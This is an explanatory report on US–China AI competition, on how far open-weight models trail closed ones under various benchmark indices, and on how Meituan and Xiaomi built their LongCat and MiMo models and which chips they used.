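# US–China AI competition and open model releases by consumer companies

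## Who is competing, and what an open-weight release is

American and Chinese companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, which power chatbots, coding assistants and software agents that carry out long tasks on their own. The leading American developers keep their best models on private servers and sell access to them, while many Chinese developers publish theirs for anyone to download. Specialist labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai made this practice famous, and companies in other industries have since adopted it, including the food-delivery company Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* likens this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash building large language models from scratch. AI abilities already spread quickly from the companies that first develop them to everyone else, and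 it is less clear whether the food-delivery and phone companies make them spread any faster than the specialist labs would have alone.

### Weights, tokens and the cost of running a model

A large language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. It handles text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. Given some text, the computer turns each token into numbers, multiplies those numbers by the weights in a long series of steps, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

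Training sets a model's weights. The developer starts from random numbers, feeds in text, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights very slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold whatever grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning the model has. Training uses thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, doesn't change the weights, and each answer costs very little by comparison. So a company that publishes its weights has already paid for the training, and whoever downloads them pays only to run the model.

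The biggest open-weight models are still expensive to run, and their total parameter counts are a poor guide to the cost. Most large open-weight models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the weights into many blocks and has a small router that selects a few of them for each token. Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only about 55 billion for each token, according to Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*. The number of active parameters largely determines how much arithmetic each token needs, and therefore speed and price. The total determines how much memory the machine needs, because the next token might use any of the blocks. At one byte per parameter, Ergo takes up about 1.1 terabytes. Nvidia's Rubin R200, a top-end AI chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's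 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, so a buyer would need at least four of them just to hold the model.

Anyone can download Ergo, but few people have the hardware to run it. People who want to run a model on their own computer choose a much smaller one, such as Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8. Most users of the large models pay by the token to use them through a hosting provider, a company that runs open-weight models on its own hardware. On Amazon's own cloud, Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens.

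### What a buyer gets with the weights

A customer of a closed model sends text to the developer or a cloud partner and gets text back. The seller sets the price, decides which uses to refuse, and can change or retire the model. A customer who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, without sending confidential documents to anyone else. That customer can also move to a cheaper host without changing models, or keep the same version for years, because the developer cannot take back weights it has released.

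Having the weights also lets developers train a model further, which is known as fine-tuning. Singapore's national AI programme built a language model for Southeast Asia on top of Alibaba's Qwen. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports that Qwen had been trained on 36 trillion tokens. The Singaporean team could build on that training and spend its effort on the region's languages. Some closed developers also sell customisation, but only of the kinds they choose to offer.

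Licences put some limits on what people can do with open weights. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which many Chinese developers now use, allow nearly any use, modification and resale. Moonshot's licence for its 2025 model Kimi K2 required commercial users with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). Ergo comes with an acceptable-use policy.

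An open-weight release includes a model's weights, while an open-source release in the strict sense would also include the training code and substantial information about the training data. Few developers go that far, and Chinese companies and state media usually write "open source" when they mean open weights. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the computer scientist James Landay warns that without the data, buyers "might not know what's in there", and that a model might send their data home. Weights can only turn input into output, so sending data anywhere would require surrounding software with a network connection. Landay's concern about provenance still holds, because nobody can determine a model's training history from its weights.

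### The standings in December 2026

The strongest public models are American and closed. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index with 65 points, while the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs the index, which combines the results of difficult tests. OpenAI, Google and Meta also ranked above every Chinese developer. Rankings based on users' votes order the leaders differently but also show a gap. In the Arena table for the last week of November, which ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduced, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first and the highest Chinese entry, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, came 22nd.

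Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December the model was about three months behind the closed frontier and that Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. Tom's Hardware gives estimates of up to nine months for the Chinese models. MiniMax, another Chinese lab, announced a 2.74-trillion-parameter model, M4, in early December and promised to release the weights.

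A company's nationality does not fully determine whether it publishes its models' weights. Amazon and the start-up Thinking Machines publish weights in the United States, while Alibaba, which did as much as any company to popularise open weights, sells its larger Qwen 4 model only as a service.

### DeepSeek's R1 and the turn to publishing

Alibaba had been publishing the weights of its Qwen models for well over a year when the most famous Chinese open-weight model, R1, came out on 20 January 2025. R1 was made by DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab founded and funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer. It was a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it had 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence, along with smaller models that imitated its reasoning and ran on modest hardware. Investors had assumed that work of this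 quality needed budgets as large as those of American companies, and Nvidia had the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock-market history.

Meinhardt and colleagues say developers took up R1 because it was free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many jobs, not because it was the best model at everything. That put pressure on Chinese companies that were charging for closed models of similar quality.

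Baidu, the search company, is the clearest case. Its founder, Robin Li, had long argued for closed models. In February 2025, less than four weeks after R1's release, Baidu announced that its next Ernie model would be open from 30 June, which the South China Morning Post described as a 180-degree turn. Fortune (2025) reported that by mid-March Baidu had made its chatbot free and added R1, a competitor's model, to its search engine. On 30 June it posted ten variants of Ernie 4.5 on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading AI models. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* counts no Baidu releases on the site in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance's and Tencent's releases rose eight- or ninefold. These counts are slightly inflated because each variant of a model can count as a release.

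Moonshot and StepFun had sold closed models but began publishing weights after DeepSeek released R1, according to Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders*. The ranking also lists MiniMax as having switched, but MiniMax published its weights a few days before R1 appeared, so R1 cannot have been the reason. R1 sped up a shift to open weights that had already begun, and Baidu is the clearest example of a company that changed its position because of it.

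R1's effect on the consumer companies is less clear. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) groups Xiaohongshu, Bilibili, Xiaomi and Meituan as "application-first" companies that began to train and release models once strong reasoning was openly available at low cost. This explanation is plausible but mostly inferred from timing. Meituan had already bought a large-model start-up, Light Years Beyond, in June 2023, so it had some ambition of this kind long before R1.

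### Which companies are the newcomers

A non-traditional developer is a company that trains its own large models but earns its money mainly from something other than AI models or cloud computing. Skywork, a Singaporean company that started out in online karaoke, met neither condition by 2025, because it had become an AI business and was fine-tuning other developers' models instead of training its own from scratch.

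| Company | Main business | Models | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan | Food delivery and local services | LongCat | Non-traditional developer |
| Xiaomi | Phones, home devices, electric cars | MiMo | Non-traditional developer |
| Xiaohongshu (RedNote) | Social media | Best known for a text-recognition model | Non-traditional developer |
| Bilibili | Online video | Its own in-house models | Non-traditional developer |
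| Ant Group | Mobile payments and finance | Ling, under the name inclusionAI | Non-traditional developer |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | Qwen | Borderline: platform company |
| Tencent | Messaging, games and cloud computing | Hunyuan, now HY | Borderline: platform company |
| ByteDance | Short video, other apps and cloud computing | Seed | Borderline: platform company |
| DeepSeek | AI models | V and R series | Specialist lab with an unusual owner |

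This report separates Alibaba and Tencent from the newcomers, even though they earn more from shopping and games than from cloud computing. Companies with cloud businesses have an obvious reason to give models away, because customers who adopt a model may rent the computers to run it. Baidu and, in the United States, Amazon belong in the same group. Meituan has no comparable cloud business, so its reasons for publishing models need a different explanation.

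Ant Group counts as a consumer company on its own revenue, although it is an affiliate of Alibaba and has experience with cloud computing. DeepSeek does not count, because it only builds models, though its money came from a hedge fund. Ownership is also becoming more complicated. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing, and Alibaba is a large investor in Moonshot. Some of the money that keeps the specialist labs independent therefore comes from platform companies. The consumer newcomers' financial accounts are of limited help. Xiaomi, for example, has not disclosed what MiMo earns, according to Tech Buzz China Insider.

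How much the newcomers appear to matter depends a good deal on which companies count as newcomers. Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce a December 2025 list of the 25 open models that users rated highest. Meituan has one entry, and no other consumer company in the narrow class has any. Alibaba alone has nine, so including the platform companies raises the count from one to ten. In July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers access hundreds of models, came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Only Xiaomi is in the narrow class, and including Tencent raises that count to two. Reports that "Chinese consumer-tech companies" drive the spread of AI may well be mostly about Alibaba and Tencent.

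### Lag and reach

Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from its first developer to others. It has two parts that are easy to confuse, lag and reach. Suppose a company sells a patented drug at a high price, and some years later another company brings out a generic copy. The lag is the wait for the copy, and the reach is how many patients then take the drug and what they pay. If a second generic manufacturer enters a month after the first, the lag does not change, but the price may halve and pharmacies that had none may start to stock the drug.

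Lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Reach is how many people and organisations use that ability once it is available, and at what price. A consumer company can change one a lot without changing the other. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro tied with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as the best open-weight model in late April 2026, with 54 points on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. The lag would have been the same without Xiaomi's model, because Moonshot's came out the same week. But by July Xiaomi was among the five most-used names on OpenRouter, so a fair number of developers had chosen its models, perhaps for the price.

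Reach is the harder of the two to measure. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, cites a government count of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide. Downloads are a poor measure of users, because automated systems inflate the count by fetching the same file repeatedly, while a hosting provider may download a model once and serve it to millions. OpenRouter records actual use, but only by its own customers, and no one's usage statistics include a bank that runs Qwen on its own servers.

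## How far open models trail the best closed ones

Estimates published in 2026 put the lag at about six weeks to ten months, and two estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of three. The estimates use different tests and count the time differently.

### Counting the time

The backward-looking gap is the time since the best closed models had the score that the best open-weight model has now. For an open-weight model released on date *D* with score *S*,

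$$\text{lag} = D - T(S)$$

where *T*(*S*) is the date on which a closed model first scored *S* or higher. Anyone who wants to know whether one company shortened the lag can strike its models from the list and do the sum again.

The research group Epoch AI publishes a table of scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. In the May 2026 edition, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the highest score of any open-weight model. Here it is beside some of the closed models that set records before it:

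| Released | Model | Weights | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | Closed | 150.0 |
| 7 October 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro | Closed | 150.2 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 153.5 |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | 157.7 |
| 20 April 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | Open | 151.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model in the table to reach 151.6. The lag is therefore 153 days, or about five months, from 18 November 2025 to 20 April 2026.

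That figure is less precise than it looks. Kimi K2.6 scored above GPT-5 Pro and below Gemini 3 Pro, so it would be almost as reasonable to count from GPT-5 Pro, which gives 195 days. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of every closed model listed above.

The lag also moves in jumps. On 19 April, the day before Kimi K2.6 came out, the best open score was just under GPT-5's 150.0, so open models were 255 days behind. The next day they were 153 days behind. No later open model in the table passed Kimi K2.6, so the lag grew by a day every day and reached 191 days by 28 May. Estimates made on the day of a big open release understate the lag, and an average over many days is fairer.

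The forward-looking gap, the time open models will need to reach today's best closed score, can be far longer than the backward-looking one. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.9 in Epoch's table when it came out on 20 January 2025. The first closed model to score at least that high was OpenAI's o1, released 34 days earlier. But o1 scored 142.8, and no open model in the table matched that until a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 came out on 25 July 2025, 220 days after o1. In January 2025, open models were therefore one month behind by the backward-looking measure and about six months from catching up by the forward-looking one.

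Today's forward-looking gap can only be forecast. In July, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, extended trend lines fitted to American and Chinese ECI scores to estimate when Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which launched on 7 April 2026 and has an estimated score of 161. They would do so around 7 March 2027, eleven months after its launch, with a 90% band of roughly nine to fourteen months. Moonshot's steeper trend gives eight to nine months. These forecasts assume that progress continues at its recent rate, and a single unusually good release could make them wrong.

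### How the indices work

The ECI treats benchmarks like exams of different difficulty. Each benchmark has a difficulty *d* and a slope *k*, each model has a capability *c*, and the model's expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(c-d)}}$$

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, a model at 155 about 73%, and a model at 145 about 27%. Epoch uses all the scores it has to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. It can estimate a model's capability without scores on every benchmark, and success on a hard benchmark counts for more than success on an easy one.

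Epoch AI refits all the scores in each new edition of the index, which can change the scores of older models. Between the October 2025 and May 2026 editions, the score for Moonshot's Kimi K2 rose from 134.8 to 140.6 although the model had not changed, while GPT-5 stayed at 150.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0. Kimi K2's increase is nearly as large as the average gap between open and closed models, so comparing an open model's score from one edition with a closed model's score from the other gives a meaningless result.

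Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index differently, by choosing a set of tests and giving each a fixed weight. According to the analyst scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the weight in July 2026. The analyst considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability. Many paying customers care about agent tasks and coding, so the weighting is easy to defend if readers know about it.

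The index also changes version, which affects scores more drastically. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro scored 54 in April 2026 and about 43 on a later version. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) lists the best open model of mid-June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, at 51 on version 4.1. In November the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The scores of 54, 51 and 47 don't show a steady decline, because the tests changed. Tom's Hardware reports that Artificial Analysis revised its method again this autumn and that the Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

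The fix is to score every model, old and new, with the same version of the index, as yaroslavvb did with version 4.1. But models from 2023 score so low on the 2026 tests that their order is mostly noise, and yaroslavvb left out one small model, Solar Mini, because the index placed it above clearly stronger models.

As a result, the measured lag for an older model can vary widely. On version 4.1, DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, came 9.8 months after Claude 3 Opus, the first closed model to match its score. In Epoch's table, the first closed model to match V3 was OpenAI's o1-preview, which makes the lag three and a half months.

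### Whether the gap is closing

Epoch's two estimates suggest that the gap has widened slightly. In October 2025, Epoch found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months since January, or 8 ECI points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The one-month difference is weak evidence of a trend because the first average covers nearly three years and the second only five months.

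The May estimate also depends on a lenient rule for what counts as catching up. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for error in the scores, it recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. A slightly weaker model will usually pass this test. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average gap rose from four months to six.

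Another way to measure the lag, without an index, is to count the months between the first closed model reaching a given score on a benchmark, such as 40% correct, and the first open model reaching the same score. By the spring of 2026, about 110 such intervals on 17 benchmarks showed open models four to six months behind on public tests, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

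The research firm SemiAnalysis reached the opposite conclusion. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. They argue that every benchmark is useful only for a time, because developers train towards it until its scores no longer distinguish models. So they chose different tests for each era, ran most of them in-house, scaled the results so that the best on each test was 100, and averaged them. They measured how long open models took to match each era's first leading closed model.

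In the reasoning era, open models took 8.5 months to catch up with the best closed ones, from o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated R1 in May 2025. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, which implies about 17 months for the first era.

The halving of the lag depends heavily on which models mark its start and end. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own agent tests, and open models needed six months to pass GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because most experts date the agent era from its release. For the reasoning era, a different choice could make the lag shorter. The original R1 fell 12.1 points short of o1-preview on the SemiAnalysis tests, but in Epoch's table it was already ahead when it came out, 4.3 months after o1-preview. With lags of 4.3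 months for reasoning and 4.8 for agents, open models have not caught up any faster.

Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* helps to explain the conflict. Doubleword, which sells services for running models, calculated a monthly lag on each of 18 measures tracked by Artificial Analysis. The average lag barely changed, at just under five months, but the lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other measures grew moderately.

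Chinese open-weight developers have probably come close to catching up on coding tests but gained little or no ground elsewhere. An index dominated by coding and agent work will therefore show open models catching up, while a broader one will show the gap holding steady or widening.

### Kimi K3 and the choice of tests

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, between two Anthropic models released 37 and 49 days earlier, a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. scaling01 estimated a longer lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, based on a preliminary ECI score.

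Moonshot's own announcement was even more favorable to Kimi K3. It reported that the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and the stronger Fable 5 on 12. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or agent work, none tested long documents, and none was a serious mathematics test. When Epoch ran Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

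Before those results arrived, scaling01 had predicted Kimi K3's ECI from its Artificial Analysis score, since the two indices usually move together. The prediction was 158.3, and the preliminary score, which included Epoch's first tests, was 155.5. The difference is within the margin of error, but Kimi K3 would also be expected to score below the prediction if Moonshot had focused on the kind of work the Artificial Analysis index tests.

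### Public tests and unreleased models

Developers can train models on exercises that closely resemble public benchmarks, and some benchmark questions end up in training data by accident. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, and suggests heavier tuning to public tests as a plausible reason. If so, estimates based mainly on public tests understate how far open models trail.

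The eight-to-ten-month lag on private tests may be somewhat overstated. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting providers, and faults in a provider's setup can lower scores unnoticed. Some private tests have also partly leaked to closed developers. OpenAI, for example, had access to part of FrontierMath, which may have helped its models cross thresholds early. These problems are unlikely to explain the whole difference between public and private tests, since many of the private ones were run carefully by a single evaluator.

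Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis report that Kimi K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their composite, but their staff still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute some of this mismatch to Anthropic's surrounding software and much of the rest to the tests.

The estimated gap also depends on which dates are used, not only on the scores. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company launched it on 7 April and released Fable 5, which has almost the same ECI, to the public on 9 June. An open model that reaches that level will trail by 105 more days if the gap is counted from February rather than June. Most estimates use public release dates, so they understate how far open models trail the best models that closed developers have internally.

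Some analysts suspect that the delay between training and releasing closed models explains why open models have recently been catching up. In July scaling01 argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models because the legal position of such releases was unclear. Cloutier and colleagues reply that long delays aren't new, since OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after training it, compared with about 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. The delay makes every estimate of the gap too short, but it can explain a narrowing gap only if the delay has grown.

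The end of the lag can also be hard to date, because open developers often announce a model before they publish its weights. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) summarises work by the analyst firm RedMonk, which finds that this delay is getting longer overall and that the reasons for it are shifting from safety checks to commercial ones. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days with Llama 3.1. For anyone who wants to run or modify a model, the lag ends only when the weights are published.

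### Estimates from autumn 2026

Most of the autumn's general estimates put the gap at three to six months. In September, Tom's Hardware reported a four-month gap from a Mozilla study in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and it later gave Mozilla's range as three to six months. Raschka's December estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days, is at the lower end of that range.

Tests of particular skills showed longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September result in which open-weight models trailed by about seven months on Epoch's benchmark of visual and spatial reasoning, which uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The lag in cyber skills was six to seven months in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

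RedMonk measures the lag by when open models became good enough for practical work. Its standard is the closed models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2025, which it considers far more useful than any earlier ones. Open-weight models reached that standard in April 2026 or, on a stricter reading, by July, a lag of five to eight months. This may be the figure that matters most to a company choosing a model, because many jobs don't need the best one.

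The highest recent figure, nine months, is a projection that Tom's Hardware made in November. It assumed that Chinese labs would lose access to rented American chips and find it harder to train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. The concern about chips has some basis, since Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of them. Nine months would be a sharp rise from Mozilla's figure of three to six, but private tests in the spring had already shown a lag of eight to ten months.

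Raschka's figure of 93 days may also understate how far open models trail. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on the current Artificial Analysis index. Both figures can be right, because American developers released much stronger models during the autumn. Open models could have matched the closed models of early September and still need far longer than 93 days to match those of November.

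### Models that run on a home computer

These estimates all concern the best open-weight models, which few people can run themselves. In August 2025 Epoch looked at models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card and found that they trailed the frontier by a year or less. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, came out in March 2025 with an ECI of 131.1, six months after the first closed model to reach that score.

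Epoch's list of its work on open models, which ran to the end of October 2026, included no update of that finding, so it is best treated as historical. Both small models and the frontier models they are compared with have improved since it was published.

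## How a food-delivery company and a phone maker built large models

In September 2026 the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index came from the phone maker Xiaomi. In June Meituan, China's largest food-delivery company, had announced a 1.6-trillion-parameter model and said it was trained entirely on Chinese-made chips. Building a model of that size takes experienced researchers, thousands of chips, trillions of tokens of text and enough money to continue after mistakes. Meituan and Xiaomi already had the money, and they spent about two years acquiring the researchers, chips and text.

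| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash (Meituan) | September 2025 | 560 billion | 27 billion on average | Over 20 trillion |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | January 2026 (technical report) | 309 billion | 15 billion | 27 trillion |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi) | April 2026 | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | 27 trillion |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | June 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 48 billion on average | Over 35 trillion |

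### Two teams that began in 2023

Meituan began developing large models after buying Light Years Beyond in June 2023. The start-up's founder, Wang Huiwen, had also co-founded Meituan. *China's Overlooked AI Model Makers* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) puts the price at $233.7 million in cash, plus about $50.7 million in assumed debt. The LongCat team dates from the same year, according to *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*, a Reuters story in The Standard. It is unclear how many of the start-up's engineers worked on LongCat. Meituan released the first LongCat model 27 months after the purchase, by which time it had spent a total of around 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) on AI.

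Xiaomi grew its team from within. It had worked on computer vision since 2016, set up a dedicated large-model team in April 2023, and employed more than 3,000 people in AI by that August. That summer it could run a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a phone. Its first widely noticed model, MiMo-7B, followed in 2025. Xiaomi's *MiMo-7B-RL* model card reports that this 7-billion-parameter model matched OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematics and code. MiMo-7B is one-eightieth the size of LongCat-Flash, so it let Xiaomi gain experience at low cost.

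Luo Fuli, Xiaomi's best-known hire and one of the main developers of DeepSeek's V2 model, confirmed in November 2025 that she had joined the MiMo team. Chinese reports said that Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, had recruited her personally and that her pay was about 10 million yuan ($1.4 million). The dates only partly support the idea that she brought DeepSeek's know-how to Xiaomi. Her name first appeared on a Xiaomi paper in October 2025, months after MiMo-7B, and the pretraining of MiMo-V2-Flash largely followed MiMo-7B's recipe, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026).

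Luo's influence on the later models is easier to see. She led the V2.5 release in April 2026 with a team of about 100 people and almost no hierarchy, according to The Standard's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.5 Pro model under MIT license, topping benchmarks*. She asked each of them to exchange at least 100 messages a day with OpenClaw, an AI agent, and said the team then did about 40 weeks' worth of research in three or four weeks. This is a manager's estimate from a podcast and may be too high. The team's size is more informative, because it shows that about 100 people, backed by a very large company, could produce a model that tied with Moonshot's best.

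### Data and design

Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash on 27 trillion tokens from public web pages, books, academic papers, code and mathematics. The first 22 trillion were a general mixture. For the next 4 trillion, Xiaomi increased the share of code and added about 5% synthetic reasoning data. For the last trillion, it lengthened the context window, the amount of text the model can consider at once, from 32,000 tokens to 256,000. In this stage it also favoured whole code repositories, with their histories of proposed and accepted changes, so that the model would learn to follow connections across a long text.

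There is little sign that Meituan's private data made LongCat better at general work. People who expect consumer companies to have an edge often point to such data, and Tech Buzz China makes this case for Meituan, which sees merchants' stock, riders' routes and peaks in demand that nobody can scrape from the web. This data probably helps Meituan's own ordering assistants. But Meituan's launch statement, as reported by 杨 (2026) in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, lists the pretraining data as Chinese, English, other languages and code. Meituan's business does appear in the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), but as a test called VitaBench, which the company built from real business scenarios and on which its own model came first.

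The two companies did more original work on design than on data, although both started from ideas that other labs had published. Meituan's LongCat-Flash varies how much computation a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the router sends every token to the same number of expert blocks, however easy or hard the token is. Meituan added dummy experts that return their input unchanged and require no computation. The router still picks a fixed number of experts for each token, but the token uses less computation if several of them are dummies. The model would otherwise tend to use too few dummies, so a feedback mechanism adjusts the router to keep average computation on target. An easy token activates as few as 18.6 billion parameters and a hard one up to 31.3 billion.

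Meituan tested dummy experts on a smaller model with 6 billion active parameters. At the same average compute, the version with dummy experts predicted unseen text better than the version without them. LongCat-2.0 uses the same mechanism, with 33 to 56 billion parameters active. It also seems close to the limit of what extra experts can do. Meituan found that a further 135 billion expert parameters brought almost no improvement, according to xyzlabs in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*.

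Xiaomi concentrated on attention, the part of a model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Attending to all of a long text takes a lot of computation, so in MiMo-V2-Flash, 39 of the 48 layers attend only to the last 128 tokens, while the other nine attend to everything. Earlier research had found that such short windows harm a model's performance, so Xiaomi trained 32-billion-parameter models to check. The model with 128-token windows averaged 46.3% on difficult reasoning tests, against 42.4% for one with full attention throughout. On NoLiMa, a test of finding information in long documents, it scored 51.2 against 49.7, while a model with 512-token windows scored only 38.5. Xiaomi's researchers hypothesize that very short windows make the two kinds of layer take on clearly separate roles.

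MiMo-V2-Flash also has small add-on blocks that predict several tokens ahead. The main model checks these predictions together, which is up to 2.6 times faster than producing the tokens one by one, according to the report. This gives customers quicker answers and makes training cheaper for Xiaomi, because the model must generate an enormous amount of text in the last stage of training.

### The chips behind LongCat

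Meituan trained LongCat-Flash on "tens of thousands of accelerators" that it did not name. It measured the model's speed on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reports Meituan's claim that it used domestic hardware for both pretraining and inference with LongCat-2.0. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a model of the same size released in April, used Chinese chips only for inference. Pretraining is much harder because thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks.

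Meituan's chips are very probably Huawei's. Meituan has not named its supplier, but it said that it made training more stable by using the Huawei Collective Communication Library, which passes data between Huawei's Ascend chips. The exact model of chip is inferred. xyzlabs traces the common identification, the Ascend 910C, to two clues in Meituan's material: the speed of the network links and the 64 gigabytes of memory on each die, the piece of silicon inside a chip. The memory figure fits, since a 910C contains two dies and the hardware list in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) implies 128 gigabytes for each 910C. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* that one analyst thinks Meituan used Huawei's newer Atlas 950 machines instead.

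The number of chips is better documented than their type, though some commentators treat both as rumours. Reuters and the Chinese account of the launch attribute the figure of 50,000 domestic chips to Meituan. English-language launch material mentions "tens of thousands of AI ASIC superpods", which cannot be literally right. An ASIC is a chip built for one kind of work, and a superpod is a machine containing hundreds of them, so tens of thousands of superpods would hold millions of chips. No outsider has confirmed the number or the type.

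Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* model card has given two figures for the chip time used in pretraining. The early version, which Meituan posted before the weights, gave "millions of accelerator-hours". The current version gives accelerator-days, which is 24 times as much. Days fit Meituan's other figures better. Meituan reported a steady speed of more than 1 trillion tokens a day, so 35 trillion tokens would take at most 35 days. Fifty thousand chips running for 35 days use 1.75 million accelerator-days, or 42 million accelerator-hours. If the run had taken only 5 million accelerator-hours, the cluster would have finished in about four days, at more than 8 trillion tokens a day.

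The amount of arithmetic gives a second check. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. For LongCat-2.0 that comes to

$$6 \times (48 \times 10^{9}) \times (35 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.0 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. Huawei's 384-chip machine has a listed speed of 230.4 petaflops, so one 910C can perform about 0.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Even at that theoretical peak, the run would need 4.7 million accelerator-hours, and no real cluster gets near its peak. xyzlabs gives LongCat-2.0's utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic, as just over 30%. At 30% the run needs about 16 million accelerator-hours, which is about 650,000 accelerator-days.

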